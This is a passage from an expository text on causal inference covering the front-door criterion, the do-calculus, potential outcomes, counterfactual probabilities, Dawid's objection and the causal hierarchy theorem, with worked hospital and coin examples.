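The next step is to find the effect of tar on cancer. Adjusting for smoking blocks the back-door path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer. If everyone had tar, the rate of cancer would be 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 4%, or 5.5%. If no one did, it would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 2%, or 3.5%.

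Putting the steps together:

If everyone smoked: 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 3.5% = 5.3%
If no one smoked: 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 3.5% = 3.7%

So smoking adds 1.6 percentage points to the risk of cancer, about a third of the gap in the raw figures. The general formula, where x′ runs over all the values of X, is:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z|x) Σ_x′ P(y|z, x′) P(x′)

This is called the front-door criterion because it uses the arrows leading out of X. It lets us remove the influence of an unmeasured gene, but its assumptions are demanding. If smoking also caused cancer other than through tar, the formula would miss that part of the effect.

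### The do-calculus

Adjustment and the front-door formula both turn an expression containing a "do" into one without it, which we can estimate from observational data. Pearl's do-calculus gives three general rules for this. Each rule applies when X and W block every path between Y and Z in an edited version of the graph, where each letter stands for a single variable or a set of variables.

**Ignoring an observation.** We can drop z if it tells us nothing more about Y:

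P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)

To check, erase the arrows into X.

**Swapping an action for an observation.** We can replace do(z) with z if setting Z and seeing it have the same implications for Y:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)

To check, erase the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Only the back-door paths from Z remain.

**Dropping an action.** We can remove do(z) if it has no effect on Y:

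P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)

To check, erase the arrows into X, and then the arrows into every variable in Z that does not affect anything in W.

The adjustment formula for the hospital follows in three lines, where x is the treatment, y is survival and z is the symptom:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x))
= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z)
= Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second drops an action, because the drug doesn't affect the symptom. The third swaps an action for an observation, because the symptom blocks the back-door path.

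The rules also solve problems that neither criterion can. In what Pearl calls the napkin graph, W → Z → X → Y, one hidden factor affects both W and X and another affects both W and Y. We can't block the back-door paths from X to Y, and nothing lies between X and Y for the front-door method to use. But the rules give the answer as a ratio:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_w P(y, x|z, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x|z, w) P(w)

Pearl had tried his favourite shortcuts on this graph without success when Elias Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus.

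In 2006 two teams proved that the do-calculus is complete, which means that if the graph and the observed probabilities are enough to determine an effect, some sequence of the rules will derive it. An algorithm can find the derivation or report that none exists. If none exists, at least two models fit the same graph and data but give different values for the effect, so collecting more records of the same kind won't help.

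Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two observed variables, X → Y, and a hidden factor that affects both. They compare two models. In both, half of the population has X = 1, and 25% of these people have Y = 1, compared with 80% of those with X = 0. If the people with X = 0 were given X = 1 instead, all of them would have Y = 1 in the first model, but only 25% would in the second. P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is therefore 62.5% in the first model and 25% in the second, and observational data cannot show which model is right.

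Completeness applies only to what follows from the graph. As Wang and colleagues point out, further assumptions can determine an effect that the graph alone does not. For example, researchers sometimes use an instrument, a variable that influences who gets a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The graph alone doesn't determine the treatment's average effect, but we can determine it if we also assume that the effect is similar enough across people.

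### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians and economists use a different notation, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they get the treatment and Y(0) if they don't. A resistant patient who would die without the drug has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. We see only one of the two outcomes, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. The average causal effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which for the hospital's drug is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15.

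Rubin starts with potential outcomes, whereas Pearl derives them from the structural model. In Pearl's definition, Y(x) is the value Y takes for a given person when we replace the equation for X with the constant x, so P(Y(x) = y) equals P(y|do(x)).

People who use potential outcomes state their assumptions differently. Besides positivity, they usually need three:

- **Consistency:** a person who gets the treatment has the outcome Y(1). This requires the treatment to be well defined. Obesity is a standard problem case, because people can gain or lose weight in many ways, with different consequences for the heart.
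- **No interference:** one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Vaccines often violate this, since they also protect the people around those who get them.
- **Ignorability:** among people with the same values of the recorded variables, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with it or without it.

Ignorability serves the same purpose as Pearl's back-door criterion. Pearl considers ignorability very hard to judge directly, and thinks people find it easier to say what causes what and then check the paths. Wang and colleagues agree that researchers sometimes assume ignorability without giving a good reason.

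One objection to structural models is that they often assume the outside factors for different variables are independent, which is a very strong assumption. For a job-training programme with three yes-or-no variables (education, enrolment and finding work), fully describing the potential outcomes takes 127 numbers. Ignorability reduces this to 123, and independent outside factors reduce it to 19. The 104 extra restrictions aren't needed to work out the programme's average effect. One of them is that whether a person would enrol if they were educated is unrelated to whether the same person would find work if they were uneducated. No experiment could test this, because nobody can be both educated and uneducated.

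This is a good reason not to assume a full structural model when the question is only about interventions, but it doesn't count against the do-calculus. Bareinboim and colleagues prove its three rules from assumptions about interventions alone, without mentioning what would have happened to the same person in two different situations. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, likewise recommend using the weakest model that can answer the question, because stronger ones are harder to test.

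However, the do notation can't express everything that potential outcomes can. P(y|do(x)) describes what would happen if everyone took the drug. To ask how much the drug helped the patients who actually took it, we need to combine the fact that they took it with what would have happened if they hadn't.

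## Counterfactuals: what would have happened to this case

A counterfactual quantity is a joint statement about the same unit, such as a patient, under different settings. At most one of the settings can be the one that actually occurred. In the hospital, for example, we might ask how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. If X is treatment and Y is survival, this is:

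P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The part after the bar describes what happened to these patients, and the part before it describes what would have happened to them if they had taken the drug.

### Pearl's three steps

If we have a full structural causal model, Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, list them under their usual names:

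1. **Abduction:** use what happened to update the probabilities of the outside factors.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for X with the value we want to imagine.
3. **Prediction:** compute Y from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

The second and third steps are the same as for an intervention. The first is new, and it is why the answer can differ from P(y|do(x)).

Of the hospital's 100,000 patients, 48,300 go untreated and die. Only 1,050 of these are resistant, so learning that a patient died untreated lowers the probability of resistance from 25% to about 2%. We then set treatment to 1, which means the patient gets the drug. Resistant patients survive with the drug and the others die, so about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived if treated.

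We can do the same for the 22,700 patients who survived without the drug. Of these, 2,450 are resistant, so about 11% would also have survived with it, and the drug would have killed the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues work out both figures and conclude that the doctors were good at choosing whom to treat.

The outcomes of the patients who took the drug support that conclusion. Without the drug, 70% of the 21,500 resistant patients and 30% of the 7,500 others would have survived, a total of 17,300. In fact, 21,500 survived. The drug therefore raised survival among the people who took it from 60% to 74%, although giving it to everyone would do harm. It saved 6,450 patients and killed 2,250, a net gain of 4,200 lives.

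### Two treatments that no trial can tell apart

We could calculate these numbers only because we know the whole model. An experiment would not have been enough, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with two invented models. In both, a fair coin decides who gets a treatment, and a hidden factor divides the patients into two equally common types.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
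| First model, type A | Survives | Survives |
| First model, type B | Dies | Dies |
| Second model, type A | Dies | Survives |
| Second model, type B | Survives | Dies |

In the first model the treatment affects nobody, while in the second it saves half the patients and kills the other half. But a randomised trial would give the same result in both models, with half the treated patients and half the controls surviving.

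Consider a patient who took the treatment and died. In the first model, this patient would have died without the treatment too, while in the second, the patient would have lived. A larger trial wouldn't help us decide between these answers, because it would still show only one outcome for each patient. Almost every causal model has an alternative that gives the same answers about all interventions but different answers about some counterfactuals.

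Records of what people choose for themselves can sometimes rule out one of the rivals. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Suppose all patients survive when they choose for themselves whether to take it. If the drug had no effect on anyone, 10% would die whatever they chose. So the drug must save some people and kill others, and the patients must somehow know which group they belong to.

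### Necessity and sufficiency

Three counterfactual quantities come up often enough to have names. In terms of the drug, they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** the probability that a patient who took the drug and survived would have died without it, P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).
- **Probability of sufficiency:** the probability that a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it, P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).
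- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** the probability that a patient would survive with the drug and die without it, P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0).

Wu and Wang connect the first probability to the "but-for" test in law, which asks whether an injury would have happened but for what the defendant did. The third is also the share of all patients who would benefit from the drug. In the hospital, the three probabilities are 30%, 2% and 7.5%.

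Without the full model, we can't calculate these exactly, but we can work out limits. Suppose we have the hospital's overall survival figures and also know that 40% of patients, or 40,000 people, would survive if nobody took the drug. The records show that 22,700 of the untreated patients survived, so the other 17,300 must be among the 29,000 who took the drug. The remaining 11,700 treated patients would have died without it.

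We don't know how many of those 11,700 are among the 21,500 treated patients who survived. At most, all of them are, which gives a probability of necessity of 54%. But only 7,500 treated patients died. Even if all 7,500 would also have died untreated, that leaves 4,200 who survived because of the drug, or 20% of the treated survivors. So the probability of necessity is between 20% and 54%. Jin Tian and Pearl published the general formula in 2000. In the report's notation, with x for treatment, y for survival and a prime for the opposite of each:

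(P(y) − P(y|do(x′))) / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ (P(y′|do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y)

where PN is the probability of necessity. If the lower limit is negative we replace it with 0, and if the upper limit is more than 1 we replace it with 1.

More data can narrow the limits. From a trial alone, we would know only that between 0% and 25% of patients benefit from the drug. Adding the records narrows this to between 4.2% and 15.2%, and also splitting the patients by symptom narrows it to between 7.1% and 8.4%. Splitting helps because every patient with the symptom would survive with the drug and 30% of them would die without it, so exactly 30% of them benefit. Among patients without the symptom, only 1.64% would survive with the drug, so at most 1.64% benefit.

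If we assume that the treatment harms nobody, an assumption called monotonicity, the share of patients who benefit is exactly the average effect. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) points out that no trial can measure the share of patients harmed, so setting it to zero must be justified some other way. But data can sometimes refute the assumption. Mueller and Pearl explain that if a drug harms nobody, the survival rate when people choose whether to take it can't be higher than when everyone takes it, or lower than when nobody does.

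### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objects to counterfactual reasoning altogether. In a passage from 2000 quoted in *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025), he wrote that nobody can observe counterfactuals or use evidence to check assumptions about them. The two invented models illustrate his point, since people could disagree about which was right and still agree on the result of every trial.

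Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, add that it makes sense to say a patient has a definite outcome under each treatment only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics fix everything that happens. Even if they do, we don't have the information to predict it, and Dawid and Senn think it is pointless to imagine what we could do with that information.

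The claim about determinism is open to challenge. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) defines counterfactuals for mechanisms that still involve chance after every cause is fixed, and proves that Tian and Pearl's limits still apply. But its approach also gives a third answer about the patient who took the treatment and died. If there are no hidden types and survival is pure chance, the patient would have had a 50% chance of surviving without the treatment. The trial is therefore compatible with 0%, 50% and 100%, which strengthens Dawid's complaint about evidence.

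A defender of Pearl can reply that what we can test depends on what we can measure. If the two types of patient turned out to differ in a gene, a trial that recorded the gene would distinguish the first two models. The question about the patient who died would then have had an answer all along, even though nobody could have found it at the time. Dawid and Senn accept that we may sometimes understand a system well enough to predict both outcomes, but they think such cases are very rare and that in all others we should work with the probabilities we have.

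Another response is to accept that part of a counterfactual claim is untestable and to state that part openly, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes. The analyst keeps everything that experiments can establish about interventions and separately chooses how a person's outcomes under different treatments are related, a choice the paper calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". This makes it easier to see what an answer depends on, but it concedes most of Dawid's objection.

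### Counterfactuals that experiments can reach

Raghavan and Bareinboim reply more directly by showing that experimenters can collect real cases that follow some counterfactual distributions. One way is to record what someone would naturally choose before assigning a treatment at random. In the hospital, a doctor could write down whether she would give a patient the drug, then flip a coin to decide. The outcomes of patients she would have treated, but who didn't get the drug because of the coin flip, show how treated patients would have fared without it. About 60% of them would survive, as we calculated from the model.

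The method can also improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim invent a user who wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening she can use either her phone or her computer. If she follows her inclination, she stays within her limit on 65% of days. Choosing at random raises this to 70%. If she notes her inclination and learns which device works best for each inclination, she reaches 75%. She can reach 80% by also logging in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements she gets before deciding which device to use for the evening.

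Another way is to change the value of a variable that one part of a system receives. In a second invented case, a college uses one program to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. It wants to know whether applicants who pass the first and fail the second would still have been refused aid if they were of another race. If the programs can infer race only from an applicant's name, the college can send the same application to each program under a different name. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 systems trained to be fair by the usual interventional measures, and nearly half still had an unfairness score above 5%. Systems trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always met the 5% standard.

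Such methods are limited because a unit can go through each mechanism only once. Once the drug has acted on a patient, we can't see how the same patient would have fared without it. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that even with the best possible equipment, experimenters can sample a counterfactual distribution only if it never requires the same variable under two different settings. This rules out sampling the joint distribution of survival with and without the drug, and collecting the data needed for the probability of sufficiency.

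Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that if none of these experiments can measure a quantity, nobody can calculate it exactly from the experimental results and a causal graph without further assumptions about the equations. However, the new kinds of data can give narrower bounds on its value.

Raghavan and Bareinboim think their work answers the charge that counterfactuals are untestable, but it does so only for some counterfactuals. Dawid would have little reason to object to the experiment with the doctor's notes, because he and Senn regard the treatment that a patient or doctor would have chosen as an ordinary background characteristic, like age. Wu and Wang similarly place the average effect on treated patients at the second level of the hierarchy, because it doesn't depend on how each patient's outcomes with and without treatment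 are related. Experiments still can't determine the probabilities that Dawid objects to most.

### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

Mueller and Pearl argue that such probabilities matter to patients. In their example of a drug with a 10% death rate in both the treated and untreated groups, suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it affects nobody's survival, everyone can take it without worrying. If it saves 10% and kills 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect it to scare off people who don't badly need the relief. But in both cases, a patient who doesn't know how the drug would affect her has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes it. If she cares only about surviving and being free of pain, she should take it.

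Their main example is about another invented drug, for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether they choose it or not. Among women, 27% of those who choose the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

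Combining the two sources shows how each group would fare under either treatment. If all of 1,000 men took the drug, 490 would survive. The 700 who choose it already account for 490 survivors, so none of the other 300 would survive with it. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table:

| | Number | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men who choose the drug | 700 | 490 | 0 |
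| Men who avoid it | 300 | 0 | 210 |
| Women who choose the drug | 700 | 189 | 0 |
| Women who avoid it | 300 | 300 | 210 |

The drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%. It would save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man faces a difficult decision.

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". The drug raises a man's chance of survival from 21% to 49%, so a doctor who knows only that her patient is a man should give it to him. If she instead tried to avoid doing harm by treating patients only when the probability of benefit was at least three times the probability of harm, she would treat no men, and 21% of them would survive instead of 49%.

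The table suggests a better policy than either. If doctors give the drug to all women and let men choose, 49% of women and 70% of men will survive. Mueller and Pearl are right that the survey contains useful information that the trial lacks. But we can find this policy by comparing survival rates with and without the drug in each of the four groups. We don't need to know how many individuals the drug would save or kill. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud prove more generally that the two methods always agree about whether a treatment is harmful when they use the same data.

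Both methods also require the trial and the survey to cover the same kinds of people, which Dawid and Senn consider very unlikely in practice. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study in two parts with almost identical designs, where patients taking the drug lumiracoxib had different results in each part. Mueller and Pearl also assume that people respond to a drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it to them, and they acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption.

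Some people think it is worse to kill a patient with a drug than to let one die by withholding it. For them, whether to use a drug can depend on how many patients it saves and how many it kills, as well as on how many survive. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argue that such preferences lead to absurd choices. They imagine having to play Russian roulette with one of two guns, one with a one-in-six chance of death and the other with a one-in-seven chance. If we give lives saved by choosing the safer gun half as much weight as lives saved by choosing the other, we prefer the more dangerous gun.

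Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice based on the same numbers can look reasonable in another setting. They describe a judge who must choose between releasing people before trial and setting cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of them but cause the rearrest of another 12%. A judge might give more weight to the harm done by the state than to the crimes prevented, and so prefer release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as we define them over what would happen under every option, not only what does happen.

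The proof shows that these preferences are consistent, but Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that policies based on them will generally lead to more deaths than policies that aim only at survival. A doctor who wants as many patients as possible to survive can work at the second level of the hierarchy, but if she gives extra weight to the deaths she causes, she needs the third level, where the data will usually give her only a range of values.

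## The hierarchy theorem: why data at one level do not settle the next

Several of the invented models so far came in pairs that agreed at one level of the hierarchy but disagreed at the next. For example, two treatments gave the same result in every trial, though one affected nobody and the other saved half the patients and killed the other half. In 2020 Bareinboim and colleagues proved that nearly every structural causal model has a partner of this kind, a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

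### What it means for a level to collapse

Let M* be the true model, and consider all the models with the same inside variables. A model M agrees with M* at the first level if it gives every observation the same probability. It agrees at the second level if it also gives the same probabilities under every intervention, and at the third if it gives the same answer to every counterfactual question. A higher level j collapses into a lower level i, relative to M*, if:

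every M that agrees with M* at level i also agrees with M* at level j

If the second level collapsed into the first, any model that fitted the observational data would correctly predict the effect of every action, even if its equations were wrong. Experiments would answer every question about what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment if the third level collapsed into the second.

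The third level sometimes collapses into the second. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a treatment, and the equation for recovery is Y ← X, so everyone recovers with the treatment and nobody recovers without it. Any model that matches these rates must give every patient the same pair of outcomes, so the rates also determine the counterfactuals. The same is true for the hospital's patients with high blood pressure, all of whom would survive with the drug.

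Even here, first-level data don't settle second-level questions. The records show only that X and Y always match, which would also happen if the coin decided both and the treatment did nothing.

### Two coins

In Bareinboim and colleagues' main example, U₁ and U₂ are two fair coins, X is whether a patient gets a treatment and Y is whether the patient recovers. In the first model, each coin decides one variable:

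X ← U₁
Y ← U₂

In the second model, patients get the treatment if the coins match. They recover if the first coin shows 1, or if they get the treatment and the second coin shows 1:

X ← 1 if U₁ = U₂, otherwise 0
Y ← 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1 and U₂ = 1, otherwise 0

There are four equally likely ways for the coins to land:

| U₁, U₂ | First model: X, Y | First model: Y if we set X = 1 | Second model: X, Y | Second model: Y if we set X = 1 |
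| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y has a probability of 1/4. X and Y are therefore independent, and half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. But if we set X = 1 for everyone, the probability of recovery is 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second.

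The difference comes from the patients in the second row, who in the second model would recover with the treatment but never get it. Everyone who does get it would have had the same outcome anyway. A statistician with unlimited records would find no association and might conclude that the treatment is useless, when it could help a quarter of the population.

A trial would distinguish these two models.

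Another of the chapter's examples shows how a decision can change at each level. Patients choose between an AI physician and a human one. Of those who choose the AI, 90% are alive a year later, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. Based on these figures, a government makes everyone use the AI, and survival is 89%. A randomised trial would have shown that survival would be 94% if everyone saw a human. But the best policy is to give each patient the physician they would not have chosen. Patients inclined towards the human do better with the AI (85% against 80%), and those inclined towards the AI do better with the human (98% against 90%), so overall survival would be 95%. A trial would reveal this only if it recorded what patients preferred.

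### The proof

The proof has two parts. The first part shows that level two does not collapse into level one in any model. If some intervention in the true model has an effect, we can build a rival model in which a single hidden factor determines every variable. We choose the factor's probabilities so that the rival produces the same records as the true model, but none of its inside variables affects any other.

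Bareinboim and colleagues build a similar rival model of the hospital. Each patient lives or dies as before, but the drug has no effect on survival. Instead, the chance factor behind the doctor's decision affects survival directly. The records stay the same, yet 44.2% of patients would survive whether everyone took the drug or nobody did.

If no intervention in the true model has an effect, we do the reverse and add an effect that does not show in the records, as in the second coin model. In the dice game, for example, we can replace the equation for the sum with X ← 2U₁ − Y, where Y is the difference as before. X is still the sum, so players notice nothing. But setting Y to 0 now makes X twice the first die, which raises the probability that X is 10 from 1/12 to 1/6.

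The second part of the proof concerns the step from interventions to counterfactuals. In one model, a treatment affects nobody, and half the patients survive either way while half die either way. In a second model, 45% survive either way, 45% die either way, the treatment saves 5% and it kills 5%. In both models, half the patients survive if everyone is treated and half survive if no one is, so no trial can tell the models apart. The general proof makes the same kind of change by taking two settings of the outside factors that lead to different outcomes under some intervention and exchanging those outcomes with a small probability. This works as long as the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship, which they do in almost every model.

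To make "almost every" precise, we need a way to measure sets of models. Take a yes-or-no treatment that comes before a yes-or-no outcome. There are eight kinds of patient, depending on whether the patient normally gets the treatment, whether they would survive with it, and whether they would survive without it. If we treat models that agree at the third level as the same, each model is a list of the shares of patients of each kind, which add up to 1. These lists fill a solid region of space.

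Records and trials settle every counterfactual only if the patients who normally get the treatment would all have the same outcome with it, or all have the same outcome without it. The same must be true of those who normally don't get it. That requires at least four of the eight shares to be zero. Lists with a zero lie on the region's surface, which has no volume.

The formal theorem extends this to any finite set of variables. The set of models in which any level collapses into a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. Informally, if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that any of its levels collapsed into a lower one would be zero.

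### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what follows from observational data alone. It doesn't forbid causal conclusions from such data, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The back-door calculation for the hospital was legitimate because the causal graph has no hidden factor affecting both treatment and survival, which rules out the rival in which such a factor exists and the drug does nothing. The graph supplied the causal knowledge that Cartwright's "no causes in, no causes out" requires.

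Data at one level can still tell us something about the next, because a level fails to collapse if the data below it leave even one of its questions unsettled. The hospital's records put bounds on the drug's effect even without a graph. If everyone took the drug, the 21,500 patients who took it and survived would still survive, and the 7,500 who took it and died would still die. The records don't show how the other 71,000 would fare with the drug, so between 21.5% and 92.5% of all patients would survive. By the same reasoning, between 22.7% and 51.7% would survive if nobody took it. These ranges are too wide to show whether the drug helps, but they do rule out a survival rate of 60% without it.

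### Does nature choose models at random?

One objection is that nature doesn't draw models from a smooth distribution, so a set of measure zero can contain exactly the cases that occur. For example, models in which a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather have measure zero among models of needles and weather. This is because "no effect" requires two probabilities to be exactly equal, but nobody concludes from it that pushing the needle brings rain.

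The objection doesn't affect the step from records to interventions, where a collapse never happens. But the step from interventions to counterfactuals does collapse for some models, and the true model could be one of them.

Two of the theorem's authors, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, therefore asked whether anyone could confirm a collapse, instead of how likely one is. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if there is a series of tests on larger and larger samples that meets two conditions:

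- if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the tests accept it approaches 1;
- if it is false, the probability that they accept it never exceeds some fixed limit.

By this standard we can verify that two variables are associated, but not that they are exactly independent, since the association might be too weak for the tests so far to detect. If a verifiable hypothesis is true of one set of probabilities, it must also be true of all those close enough to it. Ibeling and Icard prove that every case in which the third level collapses into the second has other cases arbitrarily close to it in which the third level does not collapse. Nobody could therefore verify a collapse, even by sampling repeatedly from every conceivable experiment. Any assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments is therefore unverifiable by experiment.

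If nobody ever dies with a treatment, a trial settles what share of patients it saves. But a run of survivors can't establish that nobody ever dies, because a million in a row would be unsurprising even if the treatment failed one patient in ten million.

This version is the better argument because it doesn't assume that nature chooses a model at random. The true model may still be exceptional, but we would need some other reason to believe it. In practice, though, it may not matter whether the model is exceptional. If one patient in ten million dies with the treatment, we can still learn from the trial what share of patients the treatment saves, to within one in ten million. Under both versions of the theorem, this is a failure to collapse, just as it is when a trial leaves the share anywhere between 0% and 50%.

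Other work tries to identify which models are more likely to occur in nature. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes that a counterfactual probability should not be vastly larger than the average effect we can observe. In its simple example, the probability is at most a fixed multiple of the average effect, so it is zero when the average effect is zero. That would favour the treatment that affects nobody over the one that saves half and kills half, because the second has zero average effect only if the two groups are exactly the same size. The preference is reasonable when we know nothing else about a treatment. But trials can't test it, and a drug that helps some patients may well harm a similar number of others.

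### More data and larger networks

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how many extra bits of information we need to specify the effects of interventions when we already know all the probabilities at the first level.

One of Emadi's examples has 21 switches. A fair coin sets the first, and ten more, the A switches, copy it. Each of the last ten, the B switches, is on exactly when the first switch and all the A switches wired to that B switch are on. Each of the 100 possible wires between A and B switches may be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible systems. In every one, an observer sees all 21 switches on half the time and all 21 off the other half. These observations therefore cannot distinguish between the systems, and it takes 100 bits to specify which one is real. With m switches in each group, it takes m² bits.

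More records of the same kind don't help. Someone who guesses the wiring from them has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting every effect right. But ten experiments are enough to work out the wiring. If we turn off one A switch, every B switch wired to it goes off, while the others are still on half the time.

Emadi built these systems to be as uninformative as possible, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. He also proves that the gap nearly vanishes if we know the graph, the outside factors for different variables are independent, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. But with hidden common causes, the gap grows with the number of variables in some systems, even when we know the graph.

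A neural network can also fail to learn the true causal model, even if it is large enough to approximate any function and is trained on many records. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem mathematically by defining neural causal models. These are structural causal models in which each equation is a neural network and the outside factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. Variables can share an outside factor, which allows for hidden common causes.

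Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model there is a neural one that agrees with it at all three levels. They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still holds for neural models. Some neural model has the right effects, but training on records selects only for fit to them, and many models with the wrong effects fit equally well. A neural model trained on the two-coin data could fit perfectly and put the probability of recovery under treatment at 1/2, 3/4 or some other value.

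The remedy is again a causal graph. Xia and colleagues let each network use only the direct causes of its variable, and let variables share outside factors only where the graph allows hidden common causes. They then train two models to fit the same records, one with P(y|do(x)) as large as possible and the other with it as small as possible. If the two values match, that value is the effect; otherwise, the graph and the data don't determine it. With perfect training and unlimited data, this method identifies the effect in exactly the cases where the do-calculus does.

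We can apply the method to an earlier example, in which X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both. Half the population has X = 1, and 25% of that half have Y = 1, so people with both make up 12.5% of the population. We don't know how many of the half with X = 0 would have Y = 1 if X were set to 1. One network would therefore put P(Y=1|do(X=1)) at 12.5%, which assumes none of them would, and the other would put it at 62.5%, which assumes all of them would. Real training is imperfect, so Xia and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by less than a small threshold. They tested the method on simulated data from eight graphs, four of which determine the effect and four of which don't, and the results supported the method.

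All this applies to networks that learn only from observations of the variables. As Emadi notes, his result doesn't directly cover tests that give a language model a causal graph or a story about causes, because these contain extra information.

### The cost of computing an answer

Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of computing time or memory will yield answers that the available information doesn't determine. How hard it is to reason at each level, given information at that level, is a separate question.

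Computer scientists study this through satisfiability. Given a list of statements about probabilities, interventions or counterfactuals, is there any structural causal model that makes them all true? Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, completed much of the picture:

| What the statements may contain | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
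| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums written with Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Sums and products written out in full | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums and products, with Σ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

Each entry is a class of problems, and satisfiability is among the hardest problems in its class. For a problem in NP, we can check a proposed solution quickly. NP^PP adds a tool for counting solutions. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time, and for NEXP, checking a solution can take exponential time. A typical problem in ∃ℝ is whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. succ-∃ℝ is the version in which a short description represents a very large set of equations and inequalities.

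Causal reasoning is no harder than ordinary probabilistic reasoning when statements are written without the summation sign Σ. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) proves this by translating causal statements into purely probabilistic ones that have a solution in exactly the same cases. The Σ sign matters because researchers measure difficulty relative to the length of the input. An average over 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion terms when written out in full but takes only one short line with Σ, so the same amount of work is much larger relative to the input.

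In the second row of the table, computational complexity rises with each level, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that these complexity classes differ. Dörfler and colleagues were the first to show such a rise. But the adjustment formula multiplies probabilities as well as adding them, so it belongs in the last row, where counterfactual questions are in the same class as questions about association.

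## Reading causes from probabilities: the causal Markov condition and faithfulness

In the examples so far, the causal graph has come from what people already know about doctors, drugs or tar. Causal discovery is the attempt to work out the graph from data, by checking which variables are independent of each other, either outright or given the values of other variables.

### Arrows that leave a trace

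Some arrows show up clearly in the probabilities. Imagine that one morning, in a fleet of 1,000 old cars, 10% have a dead battery and 20% have an empty tank. The two faults are unrelated, and a car starts if it has neither.

| | Fuel in the tank | Of these, dead battery | Empty tank | Of these, dead battery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cars | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Cars that don't start | 80 | 80 (100%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |

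Battery and fuel are independent in the fleet as a whole, but not among the cars that don't start. If one of those cars has fuel, its battery must be dead.

Now give the records to a statistician who doesn't know what the three variables stand for. She could use the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which works like this:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either overall or when we hold some other variables fixed.
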